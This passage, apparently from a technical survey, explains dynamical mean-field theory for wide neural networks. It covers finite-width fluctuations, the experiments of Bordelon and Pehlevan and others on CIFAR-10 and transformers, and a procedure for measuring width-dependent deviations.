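The vector $\chi$ is a random field from the initial weights, and the integral is feedback from earlier updates. The backward pass has the same structure, with the random field $\xi^\ell_i(t)=(W^\ell(0))^\top g^{\ell+1}_i(t)/\sqrt N$ in place of $\chi$ and $G^{\ell+1}$ in place of $\Phi^\ell$. The initial weights enter only through $\chi$ and $\xi$.

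### Averaging over the initial weights

The joint distribution of the random fields follows from their moment generating function, the average of $e^{\,j\cdot\chi+v\cdot\xi}$ over the initial weights, whose derivatives with respect to $j$ and $v$ give all moments. Bordelon and Pehlevan treat $\chi$ and $\xi$ as free variables and impose their definitions with delta functions, each written as an integral over an auxiliary variable, $\hat\chi$ or $\hat\xi$. The matrix $W^\ell(0)$ then appears only linearly in an exponent. For one input and one time, its average is

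$$\Big\langle e^{-\frac{i}{\sqrt N}(\hat\chi\cdot W\varphi+g\cdot W\hat\xi)}\Big\rangle_W=\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\,|\hat\chi|^2\,\tfrac{\varphi\cdot\varphi}{N}-\tfrac12\,|\hat\xi|^2\,\tfrac{g\cdot g}{N}-\tfrac1N(\hat\chi\cdot g)(\varphi\cdot\hat\xi)\Big).$$

The matrix no longer appears, and only inner products remain. The first two terms contain the kernels $\Phi$ and $G$. The third couples the forward and backward passes because both use the same matrix.

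The next step makes the kernels variables of integration too, again with delta functions. Once the values of the kernels are given, the $N$ neurons of a layer no longer interact, and the integral over all of them is the $N$th power of an integral over one neuron. Writing this power as an exponential gives the kernels a probability density of the form

$$p(\text{kernels})\;\propto\;e^{N S(\text{kernels})},$$

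where the function $S$, called the action, does not depend on $N$. If some set of kernels has an action 0.01 below the maximum, its density is lower by a factor of $e^{-10}$ with 1,000 neurons per layer and $e^{-100}$ with 10,000. As $N$ grows, all the probability gathers at the point where $S$ is stationary, called the saddle point. This is how the kernels concentrate in the theory, and the argument applies to their whole history in time. For finite $N$ they fluctuate around the saddle point by about $1/\sqrt N$, and Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field Neural Networks*, calculate these fluctuations from the curvature of $S$.

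Setting the derivatives of $S$ to zero produces the DMFT equations. Each layer has one representative neuron, driven by two independent Gaussian processes, $u^\ell$ with covariance $\Phi^{\ell-1}$ and $r^\ell$ with covariance $G^{\ell+1}$:

$$h^\ell_i(t)=u^\ell_i(t)+\gamma\int_0^t ds\sum_j\big[A^{\ell-1}_{ij}(t,s)+\Delta_j(s)\Phi^{\ell-1}_{ij}(t,s)\big]\,g^\ell_j(s),$$

$$z^\ell_i(t)=r^\ell_i(t)+\gamma\int_0^t ds\sum_j\big[B^{\ell}_{ij}(t,s)+\Delta_j(s)G^{\ell+1}_{ij}(t,s)\big]\,\varphi(h^\ell_j(s)).$$

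The kernels are averages over this neuron,

$$\Phi^\ell_{ij}(t,s)=\langle\varphi(h^\ell_i(t))\varphi(h^\ell_j(s))\rangle,\qquad G^\ell_{ij}(t,s)=\langle g^\ell_i(t)g^\ell_j(s)\rangle,$$

and the errors follow from $d\Delta/dt=-K^{\rm NTK}\Delta$. The kernels determine how the neuron behaves, and averaging over the neuron has to reproduce the same kernels. This requirement is called self-consistency.

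As $\gamma\to0$ the integrals vanish, so the preactivations are Gaussian, the kernels stay constant, and the NTK limit is recovered. For larger $\gamma$ the preactivations are no longer Gaussian. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the preactivations became asymmetric and heavy-tailed, in agreement with the equations.

### Where the response functions come from

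The functions $A$ and $B$ are response functions:

$$A^\ell_{ij}(t,s)=\frac1\gamma\Big\langle\frac{\delta\varphi(h^\ell_i(t))}{\delta r^\ell_j(s)}\Big\rangle,\qquad B^\ell_{ij}(t,s)=\frac1\gamma\Big\langle\frac{\delta g^{\ell+1}_i(t)}{\delta u^{\ell+1}_j(s)}\Big\rangle.$$

$A$ measures how much, on average, a small change in the gradient signal at time $s$ would change the activations at time $t$. $B$ measures how much, on average, a small change in the preactivations at time $s$ would change the gradient signals at time $t$.

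These terms exist because backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of the matrix used in the forward pass. At time $s$, layer $\ell$ receives the signal $W^\top g/\sqrt N$, where $W$ is the initial matrix above it, and the resulting update leaves a trace in that layer's activations. Suppose the trace is $k\,W^\top g/\sqrt N$ for some number $k$. At a later time the forward pass multiplies the activations by $W/\sqrt N$, which gives

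$$\frac{k}{N}\,WW^\top g\;\approx\;k\,g+\text{random noise},$$

since the diagonal entries of $WW^\top/N$ are close to 1. A neuron in layer $\ell+1$ therefore receives back a multiple of its own earlier gradient signal. The number $k$ is the average sensitivity of the activations to that signal, which is what the response function measures. With one hidden layer there is no such term, because no random matrix connects two layers that both change.

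At initialization no trace exists yet, which agrees with Yang's proof that the gradient independence assumption holds there. In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) prove that training residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, creates a correlation between the forward and backward passes that remains at infinite width.

Leaving out $A$ and $B$ amounts to assuming gradient independence throughout training. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested this assumption on linear networks with five hidden layers. It is accurate for small $\gamma$, but at $\gamma=1$ it no longer predicts the loss curve, and at $\gamma=1.5$ it clearly underestimates how much the kernels change. The full equations match the simulated networks in both cases.

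### Solving the equations numerically

The self-consistency requirement suggests an iterative method. Bordelon and Pehlevan start from a guess for all the kernels and response functions on a grid of time points and repeat the following steps:

1. Compute the NTK from the current kernels and solve the error equation for $\Delta(t)$.
2. For each layer, draw many samples of the Gaussian processes $u^\ell$ and $r^\ell$ with the current kernels as covariances.
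3. Solve the two integral equations for each sample, which gives the history of one random neuron.
4. Average over the samples to obtain new estimates of $\Phi^\ell$ and $G^\ell$, and differentiate the solutions to obtain $A^\ell$ and $B^\ell$.
5. Replace each old estimate by a weighted average of old and new, with weight 0.6 on the new one.

A network with three hidden layers needs about 15 rounds. The averaging in step 5 reduces sampling noise. It also allows fewer samples per round, since a kernel estimated from a single round has rank at most the number of samples.

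With $P$ training samples and $m$ time points, each kernel is a matrix with $Pm$ rows, so the method needs memory that grows like $P^2m^2$ and computing time that grows like $P^3m^3$. For 100 samples and 1,000 time points, one kernel has ten billion entries. Solving the equations takes less computation than training a network of width $N$ only if $N$ is much larger than $Pm$. Even so, the computing time grows only polynomially, whereas an exact calculation of Yang and Hu's limit takes a time that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

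For ten CIFAR-10 images and a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons, the solution reproduced the loss curves, the distribution of preactivations before and after training, and the kernels at all pairs of times. The predicted and measured kernels agreed nearly perfectly at widths of about 500 neurons per layer and above.

The theory also predicts that networks of different widths train alike if $\gamma$ is the same. Bordelon and Pehlevan checked this with convolutional networks that had 250 or 500 channels, trained to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images, and the loss curves nearly coincided. A larger $\gamma$ made training faster, although in a deeper version of the network the final test accuracy hardly depended on $\gamma$.

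### What is proved

The equations come from a physics derivation that assumes independent normal initial weights, a twice differentiable activation, mean-field scaling, and a number of samples $P$, number of layers and training time that stay fixed as $N\to\infty$. Bordelon and Pehlevan state that the derivation is not entirely rigorous and may break down when $P$ grows in proportion to $N$ or when the training time grows like $\ln N$. The main gap is the step from the density $e^{NS}$ to the saddle point, because the integral runs over functions of time and over auxiliary variables that make the integrand complex-valued.

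Yang and Hu's theorem rigorously covers much of the same ground with a different method. They write the entire training run as a tensor program, not only the first forward and backward pass, so Yang's Master Theorem applies after any fixed number of gradient steps. Their theorem requires the activation's second derivative to grow at most polynomially, which excludes ReLU, and the derivative of the loss to be continuous. It gives no rate of convergence in $N$.

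Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that a version of their equations for discrete training steps agrees with this limit at $\gamma=1$. The infinite-width limit for a fixed number of gradient steps has therefore been proved. As of 2022, the DMFT for continuous gradient flow in deep networks had been derived but not proved, because they left the limit from small steps to continuous time for later work. Yao and colleagues still describe DMFT as a physics-inspired heuristic. They prove convergence to a related limit for a class of residual networks whose depth also grows, under assumptions that keep certain covariances from degenerating.

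### Weight decay and the final kernel

DMFT also covers weight decay, which shrinks all weights at a constant rate $\lambda$. In the NTK limit, weight decay eventually drives the kernel and outputs of a ReLU network to zero, because the weights shrink from their initial values and the data move them too little to compensate. With a large enough $\gamma$, the network can settle at a nonzero solution instead.

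This solution has a simple form if multiplying all weights by a number $q$ multiplies the output by $q^k$, as in a ReLU network without bias terms, where $k=L+1$. When the weights stop moving, the pull of the data balances the decay, so the weight vector is a combination of the output's gradients on the training inputs. The final predictor is then

$$f(x)=K(x,X)\,\big(K+\lambda k\,I\big)^{-1}y,$$

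where $K$ is the NTK at the end of training and $K(x,X)$ lists its values between $x$ and the training inputs. The network therefore ends as kernel regression after all, but with a kernel that depends on the labels.

### A case with a formula

The equations reduce to a single one for a linear network with one hidden layer, $\varphi(z)=z$, and training inputs that are perpendicular and of length 1. A representative neuron then has preactivations $h_1,\dots,h_P$ and an output weight $a$, which obey

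$$\frac{dh_i}{dt}=\gamma\,a\,\Delta_i,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\gamma\sum_j\Delta_jh_j.$$

The outputs are $f_i=\langle a\,h_i\rangle/\gamma$. Let $H_{ij}=\langle h_ih_j\rangle$ be the CK and $G=\langle a^2\rangle$. Differentiating these averages gives

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\gamma^2(\Delta f^\top+f\Delta^\top),\qquad \frac{dG}{dt}=2\gamma^2f\cdot\Delta,\qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-(H+G\,I)\,\Delta,$$

starting from $H=I$, $G=1$ and $\Delta=y$.

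The error always points in the direction of the label vector, so its length suffices. From here on, $\Delta$, $y$ and $f=y-\Delta$ denote lengths. Let $H_y$ be the CK's eigenvalue in the label direction. $H_y$ and $G$ start at the same value and grow at the same rate, so they remain equal, and

$$\frac{dH_y}{dt}=2\gamma^2f\Delta,\qquad\frac{df}{dt}=2H_y\Delta.$$

It follows that $H_y^2-\gamma^2f^2$ does not change during training. It starts at 1, so $H_y=\sqrt{1+\gamma^2f^2}$, and

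$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-2\sqrt{1+\gamma^2(y-\Delta)^2}\;\Delta.$$

At the start of training the error shrinks at rate 2 for every $\gamma$. As the network learns, the rate rises to $2\sqrt{1+\gamma^2y^2}$. For labels of length $y=1$ this gives:

| Richness $\gamma$ | Final rate | Final CK eigenvalue in the label direction | Time until 1% of the error remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.30 |
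| 1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 20.1 | 10.0 | 0.37 |

The CK grows in the label direction only. For two training inputs with labels 0.6 and 0.8, it changes at $\gamma=2$ from the identity to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.44&0.59\\0.59&1.79\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inputs are perpendicular, but the trained hidden layer gives them similar representations because both have positive labels. Every sufficiently wide network ends training with nearly this kernel matrix, whatever its initial weights.

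The kernel changes gradually with $\gamma$ here, without a sharp boundary between the lazy and rich regimes. Huang and Deng point out that whether such a boundary exists depends on the model. An expansion in powers of $\gamma^2$ around the frozen kernel converges only for $\gamma<1/y$, so at $\gamma=2$ no number of correction terms gives the right learning curve.

For very large $\gamma$, the equation approaches the logistic growth equation, $d\Delta/dt=-2\gamma(y-\Delta)\Delta$. The error then plateaus before falling steeply, as in older theories of linear networks that start from small weights.

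## How large are the deviations in networks of finite width?

For a fixed number of training samples, depth and training time, the kernels and outputs of two networks of width $N$ with different random initial weights differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. Their average over many such networks differs from the infinite-width solution by only order $1/N$. The constants in front of these powers grow with the number of samples, the depth and the training time, so the width needed for a good approximation grows too.

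### Expanding around the saddle point

The 2023 calculation by Bordelon and Pehlevan starts from the density $e^{NS}$ of dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which peaks at the infinite-width solution. Let $q$ be the list of all kernels and training errors at all times, and $q_\infty$ its value at the peak. Close to the peak the action $S$ is nearly a parabola,

$$S(q)\approx S(q_\infty)-\tfrac12\,(q-q_\infty)\cdot\Sigma^{-1}(q-q_\infty),\qquad \Sigma=-\big(\nabla^2S(q_\infty)\big)^{-1},$$

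so $e^{NS}$ is approximately a normal density with covariance $\Sigma/N$. Every kernel entry and every output therefore has a variance of order $1/N$. Physicists call $\Sigma$ the propagator.

The parabola is symmetric, so on its own it leaves the average at $q_\infty$. The cubic term of $S$ makes the peak lopsided and shifts the average by an amount of order $1/N$. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes their random differences but not this shift.

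The propagator is $\Sigma=D^{-1}\kappa\,(D^{-1})^\top$. The matrix $\kappa$ contains the source noise of each kernel, which is the variance that $N$ independent neurons would produce if everything they depend on had its infinite-width value. For the conjugate kernel (CK) of one input at one time, this variance is $\langle\varphi(h)^4\rangle-\langle\varphi(h)^2\rangle^2$. The matrix $D$ (not the input dimension here) describes how a deviation in one quantity changes the others. A deviation $\delta q$ is the source noise plus the effect of other deviations, $\delta q=\text{noise}+M\,\delta q$, and $D=I-M$.

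Deviations accumulate across the layers of an untrained linear network with one input of length 1. The CK of each layer is an average of $N$ squared normal variables whose variance is the CK of the layer below. Each layer keeps the deviation from the layer below and adds new noise of variance $2/N$, so after $\ell$ layers the variance is about $2\ell/N$.

Noise at one point in training also affects what happens later. If a kernel is slightly too large, the errors shrink too fast, which changes the weight updates and therefore the later kernels. The action in the 2022 theory did not contain the errors as separate variables, because the kernels determine them at infinite width. Bordelon and Pehlevan had to add them to capture this feedback.

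The calculation is at a physicist's level of rigour. Its general form takes a lot of computation, because the number of entries in the matrix of second derivatives of $S$ grows as the fourth power of the product of the number of samples and the number of time steps. Ten samples and 100 time steps already give about $10^{12}$ entries, so Bordelon and Pehlevan solved special cases.

### One training example

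The simplest case is the lazy limit, $\gamma\to0$, in which the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is random but constant during training. The untrained output diverges in this limit, so Bordelon and Pehlevan subtract it and train the difference. Write the kernel as $K_\infty+\delta K$ and the error as $\Delta_\infty+\varepsilon$. To first order, the error equation becomes

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}=-K_\infty\,\varepsilon-\delta K\,\Delta_\infty.$$

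With a single training example, the limiting kernel is a number $\lambda$ and $\Delta_\infty=y\,e^{-\lambda t}$. The solution is $\varepsilon=-\delta K\,y\,t\,e^{-\lambda t}$. If $\kappa$ is $N$ times the variance of the NTK, it follows that

$$N\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\kappa\,y^2t^2e^{-2\lambda t}.$$

The variance is zero at the start, because all networks begin with the same error $y$, and zero at the end, because all of them fit the label. It is largest at $t=1/\lambda$.

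For a linear network with one hidden layer and an input of length 1, the NTK is the average of $h_n^2+a_n^2$ over the neurons. Its mean is $\lambda=2$. Each of the two squares has variance 2, so $\kappa=4$. With $N=256$ and $y=1$, the standard deviation of the error peaks at $t=1/2$, where it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{256}}\times\frac{1}{2e}\approx0.023.$$

The infinite-width error at that time is 0.37, so a typical network is off by about 6 percent of the remaining error.

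The average error deviates much less. In this example the average of $e^{-Kt}$ over initializations is exactly $(1+2t/N)^{-N}$, or about $e^{-2t}(1+2t^2/N)$. At $t=1/2$ the shift is 0.0007, about thirty times smaller than the standard deviation. The shift is positive even though the average kernel is exactly 2, because networks with a small kernel raise the average error more than networks with a large kernel lower it.

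Both deviations grow relative to the error that remains. The relative standard deviation is $2t/\sqrt N$, which reaches 50 percent at $t=4$ for 256 neurons, although the error is then only 0.03 percent of its initial size. An expansion of the error in powers of $1/N$ therefore becomes useless late in training. Bordelon and Pehlevan suggest expanding the exponent instead. If $\Delta=y\,e^{-R(t)}$, then $dR/dt=K$, so the deviation of $R$ is the time integral of the kernel's deviation, and a finite network behaves like an infinite one at a slightly different training time.

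With several training examples, the random part of the kernel also mixes the error patterns. If the labels excite only pattern $l$, pattern $k$ acquires the error

$$\varepsilon_k(t)=-\delta K_{kl}\;y_l\,\frac{e^{-\lambda_lt}-e^{-\lambda_kt}}{\lambda_k-\lambda_l}.$$

Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 500 ReLU networks with 100 neurons each on ten random inputs at $\gamma=0.05$. The theory accurately predicted the variance of each error pattern throughout training.

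### Why richer training makes wide networks more alike

Rich training changes the kernel, so one might expect networks to drift further apart. In one-hidden-layer networks, the opposite happens. The linear network with one example has an exact explanation, since its dynamics conserve $K^2-4\gamma^2f^2$ at every width, not only at infinite width. When the network has fitted the label, $f=y$ and the kernel is

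$$K_{\rm end}=\sqrt{K_0^2+4\gamma^2(y^2-f_0^2)},$$

where $K_0$ and $f_0$ are the random initial kernel and output. The term $\gamma^2f_0^2$ is only of order $1/N$. A small deviation in $K_0$ therefore shrinks by the factor $K_0/K_{\rm end}\approx1/\sqrt{1+\gamma^2y^2}$, while the kernel itself grows by the inverse of this factor. For $N=256$ and $y=1$:

| Richness $\gamma$ | Mean final NTK | Standard deviation | Relative to the mean |
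|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.125 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.088 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.056 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.012 | 0.06% |

Feedback through the errors causes this improvement. A network that starts with a larger kernel learns faster, so its error disappears sooner and its kernel has less time to grow. The source noise itself increases with $\gamma$. If every neuron followed the infinite-width error curve, the final NTK would have a variance of $4(1+2\gamma^2y^2)/N$. At $\gamma=2$ and $y=1$ this is $36/N$, but the true variance is $0.8/N$.

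Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same pattern in 1,000 tanh networks with 256 neurons, each trained on one example. The variance of the NTK rose at first and then fell to a lower value, and the source noise increased with $\gamma$. In richer networks, the variance of the training error peaked earlier and at a lower value. The networks' predictions on a test input still differed after training, but they differed less in richer networks.

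### Many training examples

The deviations add up over the training set. When the same linear network is trained on $P$ perpendicular inputs of length 1, the error at infinite width always points in the direction of the label vector, but at finite width the random part of the kernel also produces errors in the $P-1$ directions perpendicular to it.

In the lazy limit, the kernel entry for the label direction has variance $4/N$. Each entry that links this direction to one of the others has variance $1/N$. Every direction contributes its variance times $y^2t^2e^{-4t}$, so the variance of the whole error vector is

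$$\frac{P+3}{N}\;y^2t^2e^{-4t}.$$

The labels have the same total length for every $P$, yet the variance grows in proportion to $P/N$.

At least in the lazy limit, the shift of the mean grows with $P$, as the variance does. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe the shift as being of order $1/N$ and the variance as being of order $P/N$, and for fixed $P$ both are of order $1/N$. But their equation for the mean in the lazy limit contains a sum over all error patterns, and for this network it multiplies the average error in the label direction by $1+(P+3)t^2/(2N)$.

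The expansion fails when $P$ approaches $N$. At $t=2$ and $P=N/10$, the leading correction gives a squared training error 1.8 times the infinite-width value, compared with 1.9 from the Marchenko–Pastur law for large $N$. At $P=N$, the leading correction gives a factor of 9, but the true factor is 15. Higher-order terms in $P/N$ are then as large as the first one, and increasing $N$ and $P$ together does not make them smaller. Richer training reduces the variance in this network as well, so the leading-order theory remains accurate up to larger $P/N$.

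Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that the same formulas hold for online learning, in which every step uses fresh data, if the input dimension $D$ replaces $P$. A linear network with one hidden layer computes $\beta\cdot x$ for some vector $\beta$ with $D$ entries. Each entry has a random error of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the test error has a variance term of order $D/N$. These errors come only from the initial weights, because the calculation averages over the entire data distribution at each step.

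### Deeper networks

In a deep network, the CK deviations accumulate from the first layer to the last, and those of the gradient kernels accumulate in the opposite direction. For linear networks of depth 4 with one training example, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that rich training increased the differences in kernel variance between layers and, unlike in networks with one hidden layer, could also raise the peak variance of the training error.

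Nevertheless, the final NTK had a smaller variance relative to its squared mean at larger $\gamma$. A richer deep network can therefore deviate more in absolute terms while its kernel is proportionally closer to its infinite-width limit. At fixed depth, all of these variances remain of order $1/N$. A later section covers the case where depth grows with width.

### Large learning rates and the edge of stability

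With a finite step size $\eta$ and a constant kernel $K$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by $1-\eta K$, so the error grows if $K>2/\eta$. In practice, the sharpness of the loss (its largest curvature) often rises during training until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then fluctuates around that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability. These fluctuations might amplify small differences between networks.

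The linear network with one example and label $y=1$ allows a direct check. Its output and kernel obey

$$f_{t+1}=f_t+\eta K_t\Delta_t+\eta^2\gamma^2f_t\Delta_t^2,\qquad K_{t+1}=K_t+4\eta\gamma^2f_t\Delta_t+\eta^2\gamma^2\Delta_t^2K_t.$$

The width does not appear in these equations. It matters only through the random starting values of $f$ and $K$.

Since $h^2+a^2\ge2ah$ for every neuron, any network with $f=1$ has $K\ge2\gamma$. Gradient descent can settle only where $K\leq2/\eta$. If $\eta\gamma>1$, no network with $f=1$ meets this condition, and the kernel keeps oscillating around $2/\eta$.

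Bordelon and Pehlevan trained ensembles of networks with 500 neurons at values of $\gamma$ on both sides of this threshold. The average kernel followed the infinite-width equations, and the variance decreased during training, even after the kernel had reached the edge. This is probably because, in the equations, each step multiplies $K^2-4\gamma^2f^2$, the quantity that gradient flow conserves, by $(1-\eta^2\gamma^2\Delta^2)^2$. For moderate errors this factor is below 1, so the kernel gradually depends less on its starting value. Although the model is very simple, the result shows that oscillations at the edge of stability need not invalidate the infinite-width description.

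### Central limit theorems for trained networks

For networks with one hidden layer, there are rigorous theorems about the size and the shape of the deviations. Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020), in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow in mean-field scaling with smooth activations. They proved that $g_t=\sqrt N\,(f_t^{(N)}-f_t)$, the scaled difference between the outputs of the finite and the infinite network, has a random limit at every fixed time. The limit satisfies

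$$g_t(x)=\bar g_t(x)-\int_0^t\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^P\Gamma_{t,s}(x,x_j)\,g_s(x_j)\,ds.$$

The first term, $\bar g_t$, is the deviation that would arise from drawing $N$ fresh neurons from the infinite-width network at time $t$. The integral describes how earlier deviations on the training inputs affect the neurons' movement. This is the same division into source noise and response as in the propagator.

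Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, extended the theory to other quantities that one can compute from the network, such as the loss. They consider stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random batch of samples. Let $\Phi$ be a differentiable function of the distribution of neurons, $\mu_t^N$ this distribution in the finite network, and $\bar\mu_t$ its infinite-width limit. At each fixed time,

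$$\sqrt N\,\big(\Phi(\mu_t^N)-\Phi(\bar\mu_t)\big)$$

converges to a normal variable with mean zero. The proof uses the delta method, a standard tool of statistics that carries a central limit theorem through a differentiable function.

The covariance formula has two parts, one from the random initial weights and one from the random batches. The second is proportional to the average inverse batch size. The theorem also implies that some quantities deviate by less than $1/\sqrt N$. For example, if the infinite network fits the training data perfectly, the derivative of the squared training loss is zero, so the normal limit for the loss has variance zero.

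Both theorems keep the training time fixed as $N$ grows. The next section covers long training times.

### Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

Computing the propagator takes too much computation for real tasks, which combine many samples, several layers and long training. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore measured the deviations in convolutional ReLU networks of depth 6, trained on CIFAR-10 images with mean-field scaling and $\gamma=0.2$. The width $N$ was the number of channels. At each width they trained eight networks on the same batches in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed.

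Averaging the outputs of the eight narrow networks separates variance from bias. The improvement over a single network measures the variance. The remaining gap to a very wide network is the bias, which corresponds to the shift of the mean in the theory.

Both effects mattered. Narrow networks learned more slowly and performed worse, and averaging eight of them did not close the performance gap. Bordelon and Pehlevan fitted the training loss of the averaged outputs with $C\,e^{-R_Nt}$ and plotted the rate $R_N$ against $1/N$. The points lay on a straight line at large widths, as a correction of order $1/N$ predicts. The curve bent at widths below about 100, which indicates that second-order terms had become important. When they rescaled time by $R_N$, the loss curves for different widths coincided.

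In a smaller experiment with 64 images, the first-order formula $R_N=R_\infty+R^1/N$ fitted the measurements well. This is consistent with the theory's prediction that higher-order terms matter more for larger training sets.

Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute the slower training to a lower average NTK at finite width. The random differences between networks add a second cause. The average error obeys

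$$\frac{d\langle\Delta\rangle}{dt}=-\langle K\rangle\langle\Delta\rangle-\mathrm{Cov}(K,\Delta),$$

and networks with large kernels tend to have small errors. The covariance is then negative, which slows the decay of the average.

Comparing widths at the same training time can be misleading. In this experiment, wider networks had more variance at a given time because they were further along in training, but they consistently had less variance at equal training accuracy of the averaged outputs. Another experiment varied $\gamma$ at width 64, with ten networks for each value. Richer networks had less variance in their outputs throughout training, though their accuracy was nearly the same.

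### Networks of realistic size

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, asked how wide practical networks must be before more width stops making a difference. They used the maximal update parametrization and mostly online training, in which no data is repeated. They compared each width with the next and with the widest network, which stood in for the infinite one.

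| Task | Network | Width from which the loss curves nearly agree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images, one pass | Residual network | about 128 |
| ImageNet, four passes with heavy data augmentation | Residual network | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text, one pass | Transformer | about 4,000 |

All these widths are within the range that practitioners use. Besides the loss, the outputs on individual test inputs, the hidden-layer kernels and the transformers' attention matrices also approached those of the widest network. In the residual networks, the distribution of preactivations was no longer normal after training, but it was nearly the same at every width. The edge of stability also looked similar across widths, with the sharpness rising to a similar level and then fluctuating there.

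On ImageNet and text, narrow networks followed the wide ones early in training but fell behind later, so the width needed to keep up increased with training time. The narrow networks' bias was much larger than their variance, and one wide network outperformed an average of several narrow ones.

Vyas and colleagues fitted the late training losses with the formula $CN^{-\beta}+D_0$, where $D_0$ estimates the loss at infinite width. The formula fit very closely, but the exponent $\beta$ depended on the task and clearly differed from 1, the value given by the expansion in $1/N$. At these widths, late in training, the first-order term therefore poorly predicts how much a wider network would lower the loss. The result is still consistent with the expansion, which assumes a fixed task and training time and a sufficiently large $N$.

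To find the source of the bias, Vyas and colleagues computed the average NTK of depth-3 networks in the lazy regime. Its eigenvalues hardly changed with width, but its eigenvectors did. In narrow networks, more of the target function lay in directions with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. The NTKs of trained residual networks on CIFAR-5m showed the same pattern.

The agreement weakened when networks trained repeatedly on the same data. With many passes over 200,000 images, the gaps in training loss remained even at the largest widths, although the gaps in test performance nearly vanished. When half of the labels in a set of 50,000 images were wrong, some ensembles of narrow networks had a lower test error than ensembles of wider ones.

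### When extra width stops helping

A network that agrees more closely with the infinite-width limit does not necessarily perform better. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) studied continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in sequence and tends to forget the earlier ones. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, split into tasks with different classes, and measured the relative drop in accuracy on earlier tasks.

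Under NTK scaling, wider networks forgot less. Under mean-field scaling with $\gamma=1$, more width did not reduce forgetting, and the curves of the wider networks almost coincided. On a small version of the task with 30 handwritten digits, networks with one hidden layer approached the DMFT prediction as their width increased. The mean-field networks had thus come close to their infinite-width limit, in which forgetting still occurs.

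Graldi and colleagues then varied $\gamma$, averaging over five random seeds. At every width, the final average error was lowest at about $\gamma=0.1$ on their scale. Above this value, extra width did not help, except when each task contained many classes. In that case, features from the first task were useful for the later ones, and wider networks performed better and forgot less.

Just as the best $\gamma$ transfers from narrow to wide networks, engineers often tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it for a large one. In *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) asked when this reuse remains reliable if the number of training steps $T$ grows with the width. They call the transfer fast if the extra loss from not retuning becomes negligible compared with the loss difference caused by the width itself.

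Their network is linear and trains only one matrix, with $P$ and $D$ fixed. After $T$ steps the error in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has shrunk by a factor $(1-\eta\lambda/P)^T$. The random initial weights change the eigenvalues by about $1/\sqrt N$, and the power $T$ multiplies the relative effect by $T$. Sakai and Imaizumi proved that the best learning rate shifts by about $1/\sqrt N$, and that

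$$\frac{\text{loss from not retuning}}{\text{loss difference due to width}}\;\sim\;\frac{T}{q\sqrt N},\qquad q=\frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}+\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the data's kernel. Transfer is therefore fast if $T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$, so doubling the number of steps requires about four times the width to keep the same ratio.

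The theorem requires that the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues are simple and that the labels have a component along both corresponding eigenvectors. If all eigenvalues are equal, fast transfer can fail even for a fixed number of steps. The best learning rate still converges, but in the paper's example both losses shrink at the same speed, like $N^{-T}$.

### Measuring the deviations of a real network

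For a network too complicated for the theory, one can estimate the deviations with a width sweep:

1. Train several seeds at each of at least four widths, for example 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, with mean-field scaling and the same $\gamma$. Use the same batches in the same order for all of them.
2. At fixed checkpoints, save the outputs on a fixed set of inputs and the kernel matrices on a subset of them.
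3. At each width, compute the average over seeds and the variance around it. Plot both against $1/N$.
4. Repeat the comparison at equal training loss, so that faster learning in wide networks does not distort the variance.
5. Repeat the sweep with the number of training samples increased in proportion to the width. Measure the total variance of the training errors relative to the loss of the averaged outputs, and the operator norm of each kernel's deviation from the average kernel.

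With eight seeds, the estimated variance of a single output is uncertain by about 50 percent, and with 50 seeds by about 20 percent. Averaging over many inputs reduces this uncertainty, but only partly, because the outputs of one network are correlated. The squared error of an eight-seed average also includes one eighth of the variance of a single network, which one should subtract before interpreting the rest as bias.

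With $P$ fixed, a variance proportional to $1/N$ is a straight line through zero when plotted against $1/N$. The slope estimates the diagonal entries of the propagator, and extending the line predicts the variance at larger widths. If the average also follows a straight line, the intercept estimates its infinite-width value and the slope estimates the coefficient of the $1/N$ bias. Higher-order terms begin to matter where a curve bends at small widths.

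A variance that levels off above zero as the width grows suggests that the kernel stays random in the limit, or that something other than the initial weights, such as nondeterministic computation, differs between the runs.

In the second sweep, $P/N$ stays constant. If the relative variance and the operator-norm deviation still fall with the width, the infinite-width description also holds when $P$ grows in proportion to $N$. If they stay constant while the variance of individual kernel entries keeps falling like $1/N$, the deviations depend on $P/N$, and a larger network trained on proportionally more data will be no closer to the fixed-$P$ limit.

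## How long does the mean-field limit describe a trained two-layer network?

A wide enough two-layer network (one hidden layer plus a layer of output weights) follows its mean-field limit for any fixed training time, but the classical proof needs a width that grows exponentially with that time. Two recent results replace the exponential with a polynomial, one for targets that take a long time to find and the other for training in which the loss falls quickly after a short search.

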